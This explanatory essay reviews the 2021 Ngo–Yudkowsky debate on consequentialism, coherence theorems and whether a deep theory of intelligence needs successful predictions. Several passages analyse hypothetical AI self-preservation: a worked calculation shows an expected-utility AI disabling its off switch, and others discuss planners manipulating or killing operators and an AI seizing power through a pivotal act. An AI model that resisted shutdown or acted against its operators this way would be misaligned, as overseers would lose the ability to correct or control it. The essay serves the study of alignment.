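# Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky on whether a deep theory of intelligence can be trusted

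## What did Ngo and Yudkowsky set out to settle in 2021?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. Researchers disagree widely about how hard this will be once the systems are more capable than people. In September 2021, two of them, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, debated this in a series of long text chats. Yudkowsky thought the problem was extremely difficult. He based much of his case on a theory of intelligence in which one simple structure lies behind all effective planning, whether by an animal, a person or a machine. Ngo was more hopeful, and spent most of the chats trying to find out exactly what the theory was and why anyone should rely on it.

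Yudkowsky was the better known of the two. He had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, his opponents Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call him the "central figure" of the AI safety community. Ngo was one of several researchers from other groups who joined MIRI's discussions that autumn. In his opening message he agreed that aligning arbitrarily capable AIs looked very difficult, but he doubted that people would have to face the problem in that form, since at some point AIs would be doing most of the work.

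Ngo and Yudkowsky held live text discussions on Discord on 5, 8 and 14 September, each lasting about four hours with breaks. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, moderated. Between sessions, Ngo summarized both positions and Yudkowsky corrected individual phrases in the summaries. For example, Ngo wrote that Yudkowsky thought "it'll be very hard to" confine an AI's search for solutions, and Yudkowsky changed this to "I don't currently see how to". Soares added notes on 12 September. MIRI published the logs in November with very little editing. *2021 MIRI Conversations*, compiled by Rob Bensinger, collects them in order along with later chats between Yudkowsky and other researchers.

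Yudkowsky remarked in November that some of his replies in the live chats look evasive in writing because he had arrived with things he wanted to say, while Ngo had arrived with questions. He also asked readers not to present any one argument as his main one, because what he argues depends on where the other person gets stuck. The theory of planning takes up so much of these chats because Ngo doubted it, though Yudkowsky saw it as something close to an obvious background fact.

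### Science without a taste for power

Yudkowsky began by supposing that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the broad competence of a human mind, and that more computing power would make it dangerously superhuman. He thought that, at best, only a few groups would have such a system for between three months and two years. After that, so many would have it that one of them would give it enough computing power to destroy the world. Before then, someone would have to perform what he called a pivotal act, a deed powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His stock example was to build self-replicating nanomachines and use them to melt all GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He said that he did not actually plan to do this and used the example only to show how much power the job would take. He also thought that the job required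 an AI, because he knew of no such deed that people could already carry out unaided.

Ngo proposed a gentler candidate: having an AI make progress on alignment research faster than humans can. He expected AIs to become strongly superhuman at understanding the world before they became strongly superhuman at seeking power, and he based this on a contrast with human evolution. Human brains evolved in bodies that had to survive all day in a harsh environment, and in groups that rewarded the pursuit of power. The genome also carries so little knowledge that each person must learn about the world afresh, which in Ngo's view made people more goal-directed. A neural network that trains on mathematics or science is under much less such pressure. Ngo pointed to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had released the year before, which could do a range of reasoning tasks but showed little sign of pursuing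 goals and lost coherence over longer stretches.

Ngo put the positive case more fully on 25 September, in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. He observed that AI had mastered chess, Go and protein folding with systems far less general than people had expected these tasks to require. He thought the trend would continue until AIs were superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many types of scientific research.

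Yudkowsky did not accept GPT-3 as a guide. He thought it worked by combining an enormous number of memorised shallow patterns, and he suspected that enlarging such a model would not be enough to produce AGI. A task difficult enough to count as a pivotal act would, he argued, need deeper patterns of problem-solving, and those would not stay confined to science. He used cars as an example. Nobody can build a system that drives red cars very well but has no basic ability to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have nearly everything in common. The ability to drive blue cars comes with the training "whether you like it or not", though one can try to build a system that has this ability and refuses to use it.

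The example illustrates the claim well but does little to support it. Paint clearly has nothing to do with driving, but Ngo doubted that scientific discovery and the pursuit of power differ as little as two coats of paint, and the example gives a reader who shares his doubt no reason to drop it. Yudkowsky's claim was also more limited than the example suggests. He granted that a car-driver for red cars only is possible in principle, but disputed that gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by many small corrections, would find that design first.

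Yudkowsky had warned Ngo that a person who does not know what theorem-proving and manipulating people have in common will imagine them as more separate than they are. Ngo answered that ignorance can also mislead in the other direction, since a person who does not know how various human abilities work will tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example of someone who knows nothing about eyes and ears and so assumes that any creature able to see must also be able to hear. Yudkowsky's warning therefore could not settle how separate two abilities are without some knowledge of the mechanisms behind them.

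The two were closer on some kinds of work than their general statements suggest. Yudkowsky thought it plausible that an AI could prove theorems beyond human reach without acquiring dangerous goals, and he said that if a machine-checkable proof could somehow save the world, he would redirect his research towards it at once. He told Ngo on 25 September that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended, but not with one designing nanomachinery.

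Science in general worried him more than mathematics did. Humans must be able to read and judge the results. The AI has to model the real world to form hypotheses about it, and it often has to design experiments, which means searching for a set-up that will have particular effects. Alignment research worried him even more, because an AI doing it would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail.

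Soares thought Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether AI that is not yet frightening could end the period of acute danger. Ngo thought it might well. Yudkowsky expected that any AI able to perform a pivotal act would be dangerous by default, meaning that safety might be achievable but would take extra work that nobody yet knew how to do.

### Expected utility, coherence and consequentialism

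Behind that expectation stood a small group of ideas from the theory of rational choice. The most basic is expected utility. To find the expected utility of a choice, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Say one option offers a 50% chance of something worth 10 and another offers a 90% chance of something worth 6, with nothing in either case if the chance fails:

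- 0.5 × 10 = 5
- 0.9 × 6 = 5.4

The second option is better, although its prize is smaller. The values are the chooser's own and need not be money, and the chooser does not have to do any arithmetic. Yudkowsky told Ngo on 14 September that he saw expected utility at work wherever something gives possible futures different weights when it plans, not only where a person states numbers for outcomes.

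An agent is coherent if its choices do not waste its resources by working against each other. When Ngo asked what it meant for the parts of a mind to work well together, Yudkowsky gave the example of someone who trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples, losing one apple overall.

No consistent set of values can account for these trades. Someone who gives up five apples to get two oranges must value the oranges at least as much as the five apples. If they then give up the two oranges for four apples, they must value the four apples at least as much as the oranges. Four apples would then be worth at least as much to them as five, which is absurd for anyone who likes apples. This assumes that the trader's tastes don't change between trades. Someone who kept making such trades would lose an apple each round,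 and a clever partner could arrange for that to happen.

Mathematicians have turned this kind of reasoning into coherence theorems, which are proofs that an agent whose choices break certain rules can be led into a sure or needless loss. The rules differ between theorems, but Yudkowsky thought that the theorems as a group pointed towards expected utility, and he said that people had looked for an alternative structure and not found one.

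Yudkowsky knew that real creatures are not ideal choosers, but he argued that training brings them closer to the ideal the theorems describe. Evolution, or whatever process shapes a mind, tends to remove habits like the fruit trades because they are wasteful. The parts that remain mostly work toward the same ends, and he held that the mind is powerful to the extent that they approximate the ideal. This step needs its own support, because a theorem showing that incoherent choices can lead to losses doesn't establish how much incoherence a given training process will remove, or in which areas of life.

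The third idea is consequentialism, by which Yudkowsky meant selecting actions or plans by their predicted results. He was not using the word in its ethical sense, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results, and he did not imply that the results were good. MIRI describes consequentialism as a process that "searches paths through time and selects high-scoring ones for output". A person can be dropped into quite different environments and find food in each. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that something inside the person is in effect searching for whatever movements lead to food.

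Ngo argued that a machine could do consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist. He imagined a planner that receives a description of a situation and a goal, writes down a plan that would reach the goal, and does nothing else. It would not choose its words as a means of getting anything. Yudkowsky accepted that the description made sense and that the machine might be somewhat safer. But he said that if it were given the real world as its situation, it would become the dangerous thing one had hoped to avoid, with no other change inside it. He thought that a plan that reliably forces the world into some narrow outcome is dangerous whoever or whatever produced it.

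Ngo then asked whether training could at least get a planner to spend 99% of its thinking on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing nanomachines would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its thinking on how to kill its operators.

Soares's notes give the clearest account of why a powerful AI should be expected to be dangerous. He compared a plan good enough to change history to a laser aimed at a distant target, which will miss unless it can refocus in fog and redirect itself when it hits a mirror. Trying to switch the AI off is like scattering the beam, and trying to change its goals is like putting mirrors in the way. So the designers want a plan that corrects for every disturbance except the ones they cause themselves, which Soares called a very unnatural thing to ask for. Yudkowsky approved of the analogy.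 Soares guessed that Ngo might accept all of it and still reply that the world could be saved without a plan of this kind.

### Reasons that Yudkowsky could not hand over

How good that reply is depends on how widely the structure applies, and Yudkowsky had trouble showing Ngo this. On 8 September he said that he did not know how to make people see consequentialism in all the places where he saw it, and that telling them did not work. He believed that they needed something like homework exercises, and that they would need more of them than he had, but he did not know which ones to set. On 14 September he suggested one, which was to take an agent whose choices supposedly cannot fit expected utility, work out how to drain money from it, and repeat this a few dozen times. But in the same session he said that trying to convey the real source of his knowledge "feels doomed".

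Ngo offered to set his scepticism aside and learn, and he asked how Yudkowsky had come to his belief. By the end of the second session he felt that he had a much better outline of the view, if not its details. Years earlier Yudkowsky had argued that AI would leap ahead through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and uses the gain to improve it further. To Ngo, both that argument and the current one seemed to "defer too much to one very high-level abstraction". Yudkowsky answered that this might be what failing to grasp an abstraction feels like from the inside. He may have been right, but someone with a mistaken theory could sincerely give the same answer, and Ngo could not tell which was the case just by trying harder to grasp the abstraction.

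Yudkowsky also chose not to explain some things that he perhaps could have. When Ngo suggested in his write-up that Yudkowsky was extrapolating without a detailed account of the mechanisms, Yudkowsky replied that he had a more detailed picture. He said he refused to win the debate by correctly listing what existing systems still lacked, because such a list would help people build AGI.

Ngo could take all this on trust or look for support that someone could judge without first seeing the structure. On 14 September, he asked Yudkowsky what successful predictions anyone had made with the theory.

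## What does Yudkowsky claim to know, and why does he compare it to thermodynamics?

Yudkowsky never set his theory out in order. He explained parts of it as Ngo's questions called for them, and Soares filled in some gaps in his notes. Between them they made four claims, which build on one another:

1. A hard task takes a plan with many parts, and the parts have to work together.
2. A plan works only insofar as it resembles the coherent pursuit of some outcome.
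3. Training that rewards success at hard tasks therefore tends to produce this kind of pursuit, even if the designers do not want it.
4. The danger lies in the work that a plan does, so producing the plan by some other mechanism does not remove it.

As with the red cars, Yudkowsky meant only that people are unlikely to find other designs first. He said that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could even build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5.

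### How a cat catches a mouse

On 8 September Ngo asked whether a cat's consequentialism, its selection of actions by their results, sits between the part of the brain that recognises a mouse and the part that moves the limbs. Yudkowsky replied that it belongs to the whole cat. When a cat misses a mouse, many parts of its brain change slightly, and those changes shape its next attempt. No single part has to search for movements that catch mice. The parts work towards the same result because past successes and failures have adjusted all of them.

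Someone who inspected the cat's neurons one at a time might therefore find no consequentialism, even though the cat catches mice from many different starting positions. Humans also imagine the results of their actions and choose between them. Yudkowsky thought this was part of why humans have spaceships and cats do not.

The example shows how an AI could come to pursue outcomes even though nobody wrote a planner into it. It also makes the theory harder to check, because if every part can look harmless, researchers have to judge from how the whole system behaves across many situations.

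Ngo asked why training should produce a general planner more often than some other system that scores equally well. Yudkowsky answered that a hard problem contains many smaller ones, and a learner could find a separate trick for each or overlapping patterns that work for all of them. He thought most search processes would find the shared patterns first. His main evidence was human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who were good at chipping flint and outwitting each other, and the resulting brains could also build nuclear power plants, which had never helped any ancestor have children. Ngo again attributed this generality to each generation having to learn afresh, and they moved on without settling the question.

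Ngo also asked where the theory's dividing line falls between a program that plays chess as well as a human and a machine that could colonise galaxies. Yudkowsky said there was no very simple answer, though one factor was the ability to learn new domains. So the theory has no measure of how hard a task must be before coherent planning becomes the likely way to do it.

Yudkowsky explained why the mechanism does not matter by asking people to imagine a broken time machine that has no mind and emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. If it is a fact about the world that killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips, the machine is as dangerous as a scheming AI that emits the same outputs. When Ngo asked why a planning system could not be non-consequentialist about the plans it produces, Yudkowsky told him he was "asking for nonwet water".

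### Why a laser-like plan resists its makers

Yudkowsky also introduced the laser comparison. The light in a laser moves in step although no part of the device checks every photon, and he thought the many small steps of a successful chain of reasoning line up in a similar way. Soares applied this to plans. He said that a plan for saving the world written by GPT-3 would include impossible actions and actions that undo each other, whereas the actions in a plan that works reinforce each other. But the mathematics doesn't determine what a plan is aimed at, so someone who saw a plan strong enough to steer history could infer that it was aimed at something without being able to tell what.

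A small calculation shows why Soares expected such a plan to include resisting shutdown. Suppose an AI assigns a value of 10 to finishing its task and 0 to being switched off early, and there is a 20% chance that people will switch it off. Suppose also that it can disable the switch with certainty, but doing so subtracts 1 from the value of the outcome.

- Leave the switch alone: 0.8 × 10 = 8
- Disable the switch: 10 − 1 = 9

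The AI does better by disabling the switch, although it has no fear of death and no dislike of people. The designers could try assigning a value to being switched off. If they choose 4, leaving the switch alone is worth 8.8, which is still too little to stop the AI from disabling it. If they choose 11, the AI would rather be switched off than finish, so it has a reason to provoke people into switching it off. If they choose 10, it is indifferent between finishing and being switched off, so it has no reason to repair the switch if it breaks.

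Yudkowsky recalled a workshop where a roomful of people spent several days trying to describe a system that would let people shut it down without steering them into doing so. Every proposal failed. He was unimpressed by solutions from outside MIRI. In one kind, a system learns only from situations it has already been in, and its designers leave shutdowns out of its training so that it never learns to avoid them. He pointed out that such a system cannot imagine and plan for something it has never seen.

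The workshop is decent evidence that the problem is hard for an agent that maximises expected utility. Ngo could accept this and still doubt that the first very capable AIs would be enough like such an agent to have the problem in full.

### The Carnot limit

Yudkowsky turned to thermodynamics to explain how a theory about ideal planners could apply to real and untidy ones. A heat engine, such as a steam turbine, takes in heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and releases the rest to something colder. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that such an engine has a maximum efficiency, which depends only on the two temperatures:

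maximum efficiency = 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature)

The temperatures are in kelvin, a scale that starts at absolute zero. With a hot side at 600 K and a cold side at 300 K, the limit is 1 − 300/600, or 50%.

Suppose an inventor announces an engine that is 60% efficient at these temperatures but keeps the design secret. For every 100 joules of heat, it supposedly does 60 joules of work and releases 40 joules to the cold side. A physicist can refute this without seeing the design. An ideal Carnot engine can run backwards, using 50 joules of work to take 50 joules of heat from the cold side and deliver 100 to the hot side. If the inventor's engine drives one of these, the hot side gets back the 100 joules it gave up, while the cold side receives 40 and loses 50. The 10 joules of work left over come entirely from the cold side's heat.

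A pair of machines like this could drive a ship forever on heat from the sea, with no fuel and nothing colder to release heat into. Together they would be a perpetual motion machine, which the second law of thermodynamics rules out regardless of the details of the inventor's design.

On 8 September, Yudkowsky used the comparison to answer people who dismiss ideal expected utility maximisers because nobody is going to build one. He thought that people who meet a crisp, formal version of an idea tend to take it for the only real version. To him, their objection was like asking why an engine should obey thermodynamics when it is not one of the Carnot engines in the physics textbook. No working engine is a Carnot engine, but the thermodynamic limit on efficiency applies to all engines. Similarly, he thought, humans contain bits and pieces that add up to an imperfect "shadow" of consequentialism,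 and they get things done only insofar as they resemble the ideal.

Yudkowsky also complained that when he talked someone out of one perpetual motion machine, they would come back with a more complicated one, until the mistake was too complicated for them to follow the refutation. For example, people who saw why an expected utility maximiser resists shutdown would propose an agent that was just as capable but did not use expected utilities. If his theory is like the second law, he can reject such a proposal before he finds the particular mistake in it, but if it is not, he may be rejecting a design that works.

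### What kind of knowledge this would be

In *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge* (December 2021), the alignment researcher Adam Shimi drew on Yudkowsky's older writings to describe deep knowledge as knowledge of the causes behind a pattern. Someone who has enjoyed the same restaurant dish twenty times can expect to enjoy it again, but they would need to know what makes it good to predict whether it will still be good with a different cook. On Shimi's reading, deep knowledge mainly rules out whole classes of hypotheses, and often leaves open which of the remaining ones is right.

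This fits Yudkowsky's 2008 statement that his understanding of optimisation supported only loose, qualitative conclusions. He could say that progress should speed up at a certain point, but not that its doubling time should halve. In this respect his theory is weaker than Carnot's, which gives a maximum efficiency for any pair of temperatures.

Shimi's essay also discussed Einstein, whom Yudkowsky admired for reaching general relativity largely by reasoning from principles about what physical laws look like. A reader objected that Einstein had spent more than a year on a wrong path, and left it partly because his calculations did not match the orbit of Mercury. Shimi agreed that Yudkowsky probably overstated the case, but thought the principles had still eliminated most of the possible theories. Both points seem right, because good principles can greatly narrow a search and still leave someone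 with a wrong answer until they check it against measurements.

Yudkowsky illustrated his remark about homework exercises with a story from the physicist Richard Feynman. Feynman had met students who could recite that light is polarised when it reflects from "a medium with an index", but did not realise that this included sunlight reflecting off water. Yudkowsky thought that people who had learned the definition of consequentialism similarly failed to recognise it in a cat.

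Yudkowsky himself needed more examples than human intelligence and natural selection to grasp the general idea. It came to him when he wrote an unpublished story about a time loop that had to be self-consistent. The loop killed the people who had built the time machine, because they would otherwise have stopped the journey it depended on.

People often learn abstract ideas through cases rather than definitions. But Feynman's students could have held a polarising filter up to the glare and watched it dim. Yudkowsky's decisive example was fiction, and he did not offer Ngo a way to distinguish someone who had learned to see consequentialism from someone who had only learned to describe things in those terms.

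### What the coherence theorems prove

If planning has something like a second law, the obvious candidates are the coherence theorems, the proofs about sure or needless losses that lay behind the fruit trades. Yudkowsky called them "a dozen mathematical spotlights" on a single structure. The second law is a measured fact about the world, while a theorem needs no measurement but applies only where its assumptions hold. The Carnot limit has conditions too, since it covers only heat engines and not, for example, electric motors, which can be more than 90% efficient. But engineers can find out whether a machine runs on heat, and they can measure both temperatures. Nobody has a comparable way to measure how incoherent an AI can be and still be capable.

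Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who took part in some of the later MIRI chats, had raised a more basic problem in 2018, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. He argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to every complete history of the world in which it makes exactly the twitches it does make, and 0 to every other history. A function like this can be constructed for any behaviour, so we can't predict anything about what a system will do just from knowing that it maximises some utility function. Ngo had examined this argument in February 2019 and concluded that Shah was broadly right, though he thought the issue was more complex than Shah had made it.

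One reply is that the theorems matter because they reveal a pressure towards consistency. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued that a creature that keeps losing things it cares about through inconsistent choices has a reason to become more consistent. This pushes it towards being a consistent maximiser even if it isn't one now. Neither this argument nor the theorems show how strong the push is.

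John Wentworth and David Lorell (2024) answered Shah's point more directly in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. They described a small world in which an agent cares only about the world's final state. Suppose the agent can move from any state to any other at each step, but always stays where it is. If it starts in state A, it could move to state B, so staying is optimal only if A is at least as good as B. If it starts in B, staying is optimal only if B is at least as good as A. The same holds for every pair of states, so the agent's behaviour is optimal only if it values all final states equally.

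Some behaviour therefore fits no real preference about final outcomes, so the claim that an AI acts on such a preference rules that behaviour out. Shah's trick works because it lets the agent value whole histories, including its own movements. But Wentworth and Lorell get their result by assuming that the agent cares about how things end up. A critic can accept the theorem and still doubt that trained AIs will care about outcomes in this way.

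In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) argued that no theorem establishes the common claim that an agent is liable to choose something worse than another available option unless the agent can be represented as maximising expected utility. The famous results assume that the agent's preferences obey certain rules. One rule is completeness, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

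Someone choosing between a job in Paris and a job in Rome might be unable to rank them. They are not indifferent, because a slightly higher salary for either job would not decide it. If they swap the Paris job for the Rome job, and then swap the Rome job for the same Paris job at a slightly lower salary, they end up worse off than they started. They can avoid this loss, even though their preferences are still incomplete, by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down.

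The example is relevant to the shutdown problem because an AI with no preference between being switched off and continuing to run might have no reason to interfere with its off switch.

In the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, one reader said that the title was wrong and that Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness. Others objected to his definition of "coherence theorem". Yudkowsky had used the term more loosely, for any result showing that an agent that avoids a certain kind of self-defeating choice is consistent in a certain way, and many theorems fit that description.

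One could also reply that the job-seeker's policy makes them act much as if they had a complete ranking. Once they have given up the Paris job for Rome, they treat Rome as better than the lower-paid Paris job, just as someone with a firm preference would. Thornley still seems right about the strong statement, because avoiding needless loss does not by itself force an agent to rank everything. The looser definition allows the word "theorem" but does not restore the conclusion that an agent must have a complete ranking.

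### Humans, von Neumann and the first superhuman AIs

Ngo had an objection that did not depend on the theorems. Humans are the most capable planners anyone has seen, yet they depart from the ideal in many ways. Their goals, styles of reasoning and willingness to conform vary greatly with the culture they grow up in. So the first AIs to surpass humans might also depart far from the ideal, and designers might be able to choose some of the departures through training.

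Yudkowsky called humans "broken things". He thought they were about as bad at thinking as a species could be and still build computers, because if a lower level of intelligence had been enough, the conversation would have happened at that level. He warned Ngo not to expect human quirks in AIs, and thought these quirks already begin to shrink among the most able people. His example was John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped to develop the theory of expected utility. Besides his work in mathematics and science, von Neumann was fairly reflective, had opinions about politics and thought about utility functions. Yudkowsky added that a pivotal act would need an AI noticeably better than humans at engineering, so the AI's quirks would be smaller still.

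This is weak support for a claim about minds in general. Von Neumann is one person, and knowing the theory of rational choice is different from living by it. Two days later, commenting on Ngo's summary, Yudkowsky wrote that awareness of utility functions makes very little difference to how effective people are, because humans are so bad at reflecting on themselves. Ngo later called the comparison with von Neumann one of the weakest parts of Yudkowsky's argument and regretted not pressing him on it. Yudkowsky's point about how much power a pivotal act takes is stronger, but it depends on his view of what would save the world, which Ngo also disputed.

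Yudkowsky claimed less certainty for his theory than for thermodynamics. He told Ngo on 14 September that if this were a matter of thermodynamics, he would just say that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, and they would not be having the debate. Instead, he said what seemed likely and watched for a "miracle", his word for a lucky surprise that his model did not predict. He put the chance that a miracle would save the world at less than 10%. He said much of his pessimism came from how unprepared people seemed to be to take advantage of one.

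## Should a deep theory be trusted without successful advance predictions?

Ngo asked whether the predictive successes of economics were important evidence for expected utility theory, or whether the theory had other successes. He meant this as a quick clarification before he and Yudkowsky discussed governments, but they discussed it for the next fifty minutes.

Yudkowsky thought economics was too narrow a place to look for evidence. He offered the Apollo space programme as deeper evidence, because natural selection had trained "protein blobs" to run around the savanna and they had also gone to the moon. Ngo replied that he wanted successful predictions people had made using the theory, not evidence in general.

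### Predictions that people had already made

Yudkowsky said deep theories seldom made successful advance predictions, because people had usually reached the same predictions earlier by shallower routes. His example was evolutionary psychology, which explains how people think and feel by what helped their ancestors reproduce. It predicts that humans will enjoy activities associated with reproduction. An imaginary sceptic called Simplicio first takes this to mean dressing up for dates. When he learns that it means orgasms, he dismisses the prediction as common sense. Yudkowsky thought Simplicio was forgetting that, without evolution, creatures might as easily have enjoyed rolling down hills.

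Yudkowsky regarded expected utility in the same way. People want some things more than others, think some outcomes more likely than others, and combine the two when they choose. If a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for another. He also offered an advance prediction that a large neural network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to weigh outcomes and the paths to them in roughly this way. Ngo repeated that he was asking for predictions that had already succeeded.

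Ngo agreed that fitting known facts counts in a theory's favour, and that most of a powerful theory's predictions will not be new. But people had derived novel predictions from evolution, and he expected a theory as deep as Yudkowsky's to offer insights in unexpected areas too. He worried that people commonly overestimate how much the data support a theory when it fits them very well, and he thought falsifiable predictions were about the only reliable protection against this. Many people had misapplied evolutionary psychology, for example, and it was hard to tell who had done so without asking them to predict something.

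Yudkowsky asked how Ngo could ever be convinced of the theory if it were true. He said general intelligence offered only two major data points, natural selection and humans. People could reason carefully about those, or they could profess modesty while relying on some other, unstated theory. He said he would love to have detailed, experimentally confirmed predictions, but implied that this was unrealistic. Ngo thought that having only two data points made it worse that nobody had used the theory to predict anything about them.

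Yudkowsky then asked whether numbers, addition and probability were deep fundamental theories. Ngo said they were, and that all three had led to successful novel predictions. For probability, he named most applications of the central limit theorem, which is that the average of many independent random quantities tends to follow a bell curve even when the quantities themselves do not. For example, a die is equally likely to land on any number from 1 to 6, but if you repeatedly roll it 100 times and take the average, you can predict that the averages will form roughly a bell curve around 3.5.

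Yudkowsky answered that in that case he could claim credit for every algorithm that uses expected utility, including the rules for when to stop searching and accept an offer. He thought this was too easy and had little to do with what happens inside an AGI. Ngo found such examples better than nothing but unsatisfying, because they drew on shallower properties of the theory.

By this point they disagreed about how to act on weak evidence. Yudkowsky said that he adjusted his confidence to allow for possible bias and then carried on. He pointed to superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting political events, who often manage without any clearly stated theory. Ngo objected that he had never recommended helplessness. He said he was pointing to a large warning sign, which Yudkowsky seemed to be speeding past while denying that such signs existed.

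Yudkowsky compared himself to someone lost in a forest who tries to work out which way is north, without first announcing that he lacks a tested theory of forests. He agreed that such a person should not walk as confidently as someone with a map. Ngo replied that he thought they were less lost than Yudkowsky did, so it was relevant that the theory implying they were lost had weaknesses.

The example of superforecasters supports Ngo's case more than Yudkowsky's. Superforecasters have long records of scored predictions, so other people can trust them without a theory. Ngo was asking for something close to such a record.

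### What a commonplace prediction is worth

Soares thought that the two were going in circles, perhaps because they disagreed about which conclusions people may draw from which observations. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, helps to separate what each of them had right. Suppose someone considers a theory and its rival equally likely, and then sees an outcome that both had given some probability. To find the theory's new probability, divide the probability it gave the outcome by the sum of the two:

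- Theory 99%, rival 95%: 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.95) ≈ 51%
- Theory 80%, rival 10%: 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.10) ≈ 89%

In the first case, both the theory and its rival made the outcome almost certain, so observing it hardly raised the theory's probability. It would take about fifty independent successes of this sort to raise that probability to 89%. Yudkowsky had many everyday examples, but they are far from independent. Someone who knows that people wanted things on Monday learns very little by finding that they want things on Tuesday.

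The formula does not include when a prediction was made. Yudkowsky was therefore right that known facts can be strong evidence. Human enjoyment of sex, for example, is excellent evidence against a theory on which people would have been just as likely to enjoy rolling down hills. But Ngo did not hold a theory like that. Although he doubted that the first very capable AIs would come close to the ideal, he agreed that people want things and make plans, so his view also predicts that people will look for ways around a regulation.

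Ngo's concern about human error applies to the numbers that go into the formula. A person who already knows the outcome may say their theory gave it an 80% chance, when they would have said 20% beforehand. If the theory's figure is 20% and the rival's is 10%, belief in the theory rises only to 67%. An advance prediction prevents this mistake because the forecaster has to choose the number before knowing the outcome.

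### A crisp abstraction or an evocative metaphor

The argument continued in public comments after MIRI published the log. Rob Bensinger later copied the two central comments into another log in the series, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*.

Yudkowsky argued that Ngo had treated two different kinds of idea as one. Newtonian gravity is a claim about the physical world, and people rightly admire it for predicting the existence of Neptune. Probability theory is a body of valid reasoning, and Yudkowsky suspected that Ngo had cited the central limit theorem because he could not think of a prediction like that of Neptune. Yudkowsky thought the two kinds of idea had to meet different standards. For an abstraction such as expected utility, he thought people should ask how anyone knows that some real thing comes close to it. Similarly, people should have asked Newton how he knew that the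 planets moved as he described, without first requiring him to show that calculus had already produced something valuable.

Ngo accepted the point about calculus, because its application to mechanics is defined clearly enough to leave little room for confusion. With consequentialism, he first needed to know whether the abstraction made sense at all, because Yudkowsky had it in his head and Ngo did not. When Yudkowsky told him that consequentialism predicted something, Ngo was in much the same position as if the investor George Soros had said that reflexivity predicted it. Reflexivity is Soros's theory that investors' beliefs about a market change the market itself.

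Ngo wanted to distinguish crisp abstractions from "evocative metaphors". He thought a full explanation would be the best way to do this, and had asked for impressive advance predictions only as a backup. In another comment he said that being asked how expected utility is wrong about AI felt like being asked how fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy, where money does flow. He admitted he was exaggerating, since he did think there was something very important about consequentialism.

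Another commenter gave him some support by pointing out that a system can be consequentialist without maximizing expected utility. A system with enormous resources could reach its goals while wasting a lot on the way, so it would select actions by their results without being very coherent. The commenter knew of no good mathematical formulation of what Yudkowsky meant by consequentialism, which made it hard to check whether two people were discussing the same thing.

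Yudkowsky seems right to separate the two kinds of idea, but he still needs evidence that trained AIs will come close to maximising expected utility.

Some commenters, including dxu, thought Ngo was asking for the wrong thing. dxu observed that the conservation of energy follows from symmetries in the laws of physics, and that anyone who has understood this can no longer coherently imagine a universe like ours without it. A critic would have to find a flaw in the derivation or its premises to shake that person's confidence, and Ngo's questions looked to dxu like an attempt at a shortcut. Ngo replied that this put the burden of proof in the wrong place, because people who followed the same rule would also have to believe in deep theories linking AGI to capitalism, symbolic logic and much else.

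Another commenter suggested that counterexamples could expose the bad theories. For example, an AI that kills everyone would be a counterexample to the theory that AGI is the next step in capitalism. Ngo thought a believer could call this the latest stage in capitalism's growing destructiveness. The commenter replied that people know a real counterexample when they see it, and advised those in Yudkowsky's position to trust their intuitions.

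Ngo was happy for Yudkowsky to trust his own intuitions, but asked what outside observers should believe if they don't have time to absorb and evaluate those intuitions. Yudkowsky might have good grounds for his confidence but be unable to pass them on, and outsiders would then have no reason to share it.

### What bacteria should not do

John Wentworth shared Yudkowsky's sense that some theories generalise much better than others and that people can learn to recognise them. When a reader asked what counted as a nontrivial prediction, he gave an example from biology.

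Bacteria can often turn substance A into substance B and back, because their surroundings sometimes supply more A and sometimes more B. Doing both at once would usually waste energy, so a bacterium should suppress one of the two reactions. Wentworth extended this to whole networks of reactions. He predicted that at any given time, one can assign a value to every substance in the cell such that the cell suppresses each reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

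Suppose that turning A into B uses up one unit of fuel, and that turning B back into A recovers none of it. If the cell runs both reactions, any such values must satisfy two conditions:

- B is worth at least as much as A plus the fuel.
- A is worth at least as much as B.

Both can be true only if the fuel is worth nothing, which is absurd when the cell does so much work to make it. The cell is losing fuel in the same way that the apple was lost in the fruit trades.

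Probabilities matter when an organism stores something for later. If fat is worth 2 in times of plenty and 10 in a famine, and the organism acts as if a famine has a 25% chance, then stored fat should be worth 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4. The same 25% should fit how the organism stores everything else.

Wentworth expected occasional exceptions. Cells sometimes burn energy to hold a concentration steady or to respond quickly, especially when they send signals. He therefore also predicted that researchers who investigate apparent waste will usually find that it does something useful they had not understood. If they found nothing, he said, it would be "a very big strike against expected utility theory".

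Astronomers have used this fallback with mixed results. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they supposed an unseen planet was pulling on it, and they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed, they looked for another unseen planet, but there wasn't one, and Newton's theory was wrong. Biologists who wanted to test Wentworth's prediction would need to agree beforehand how long to search and what would count as a useful function.

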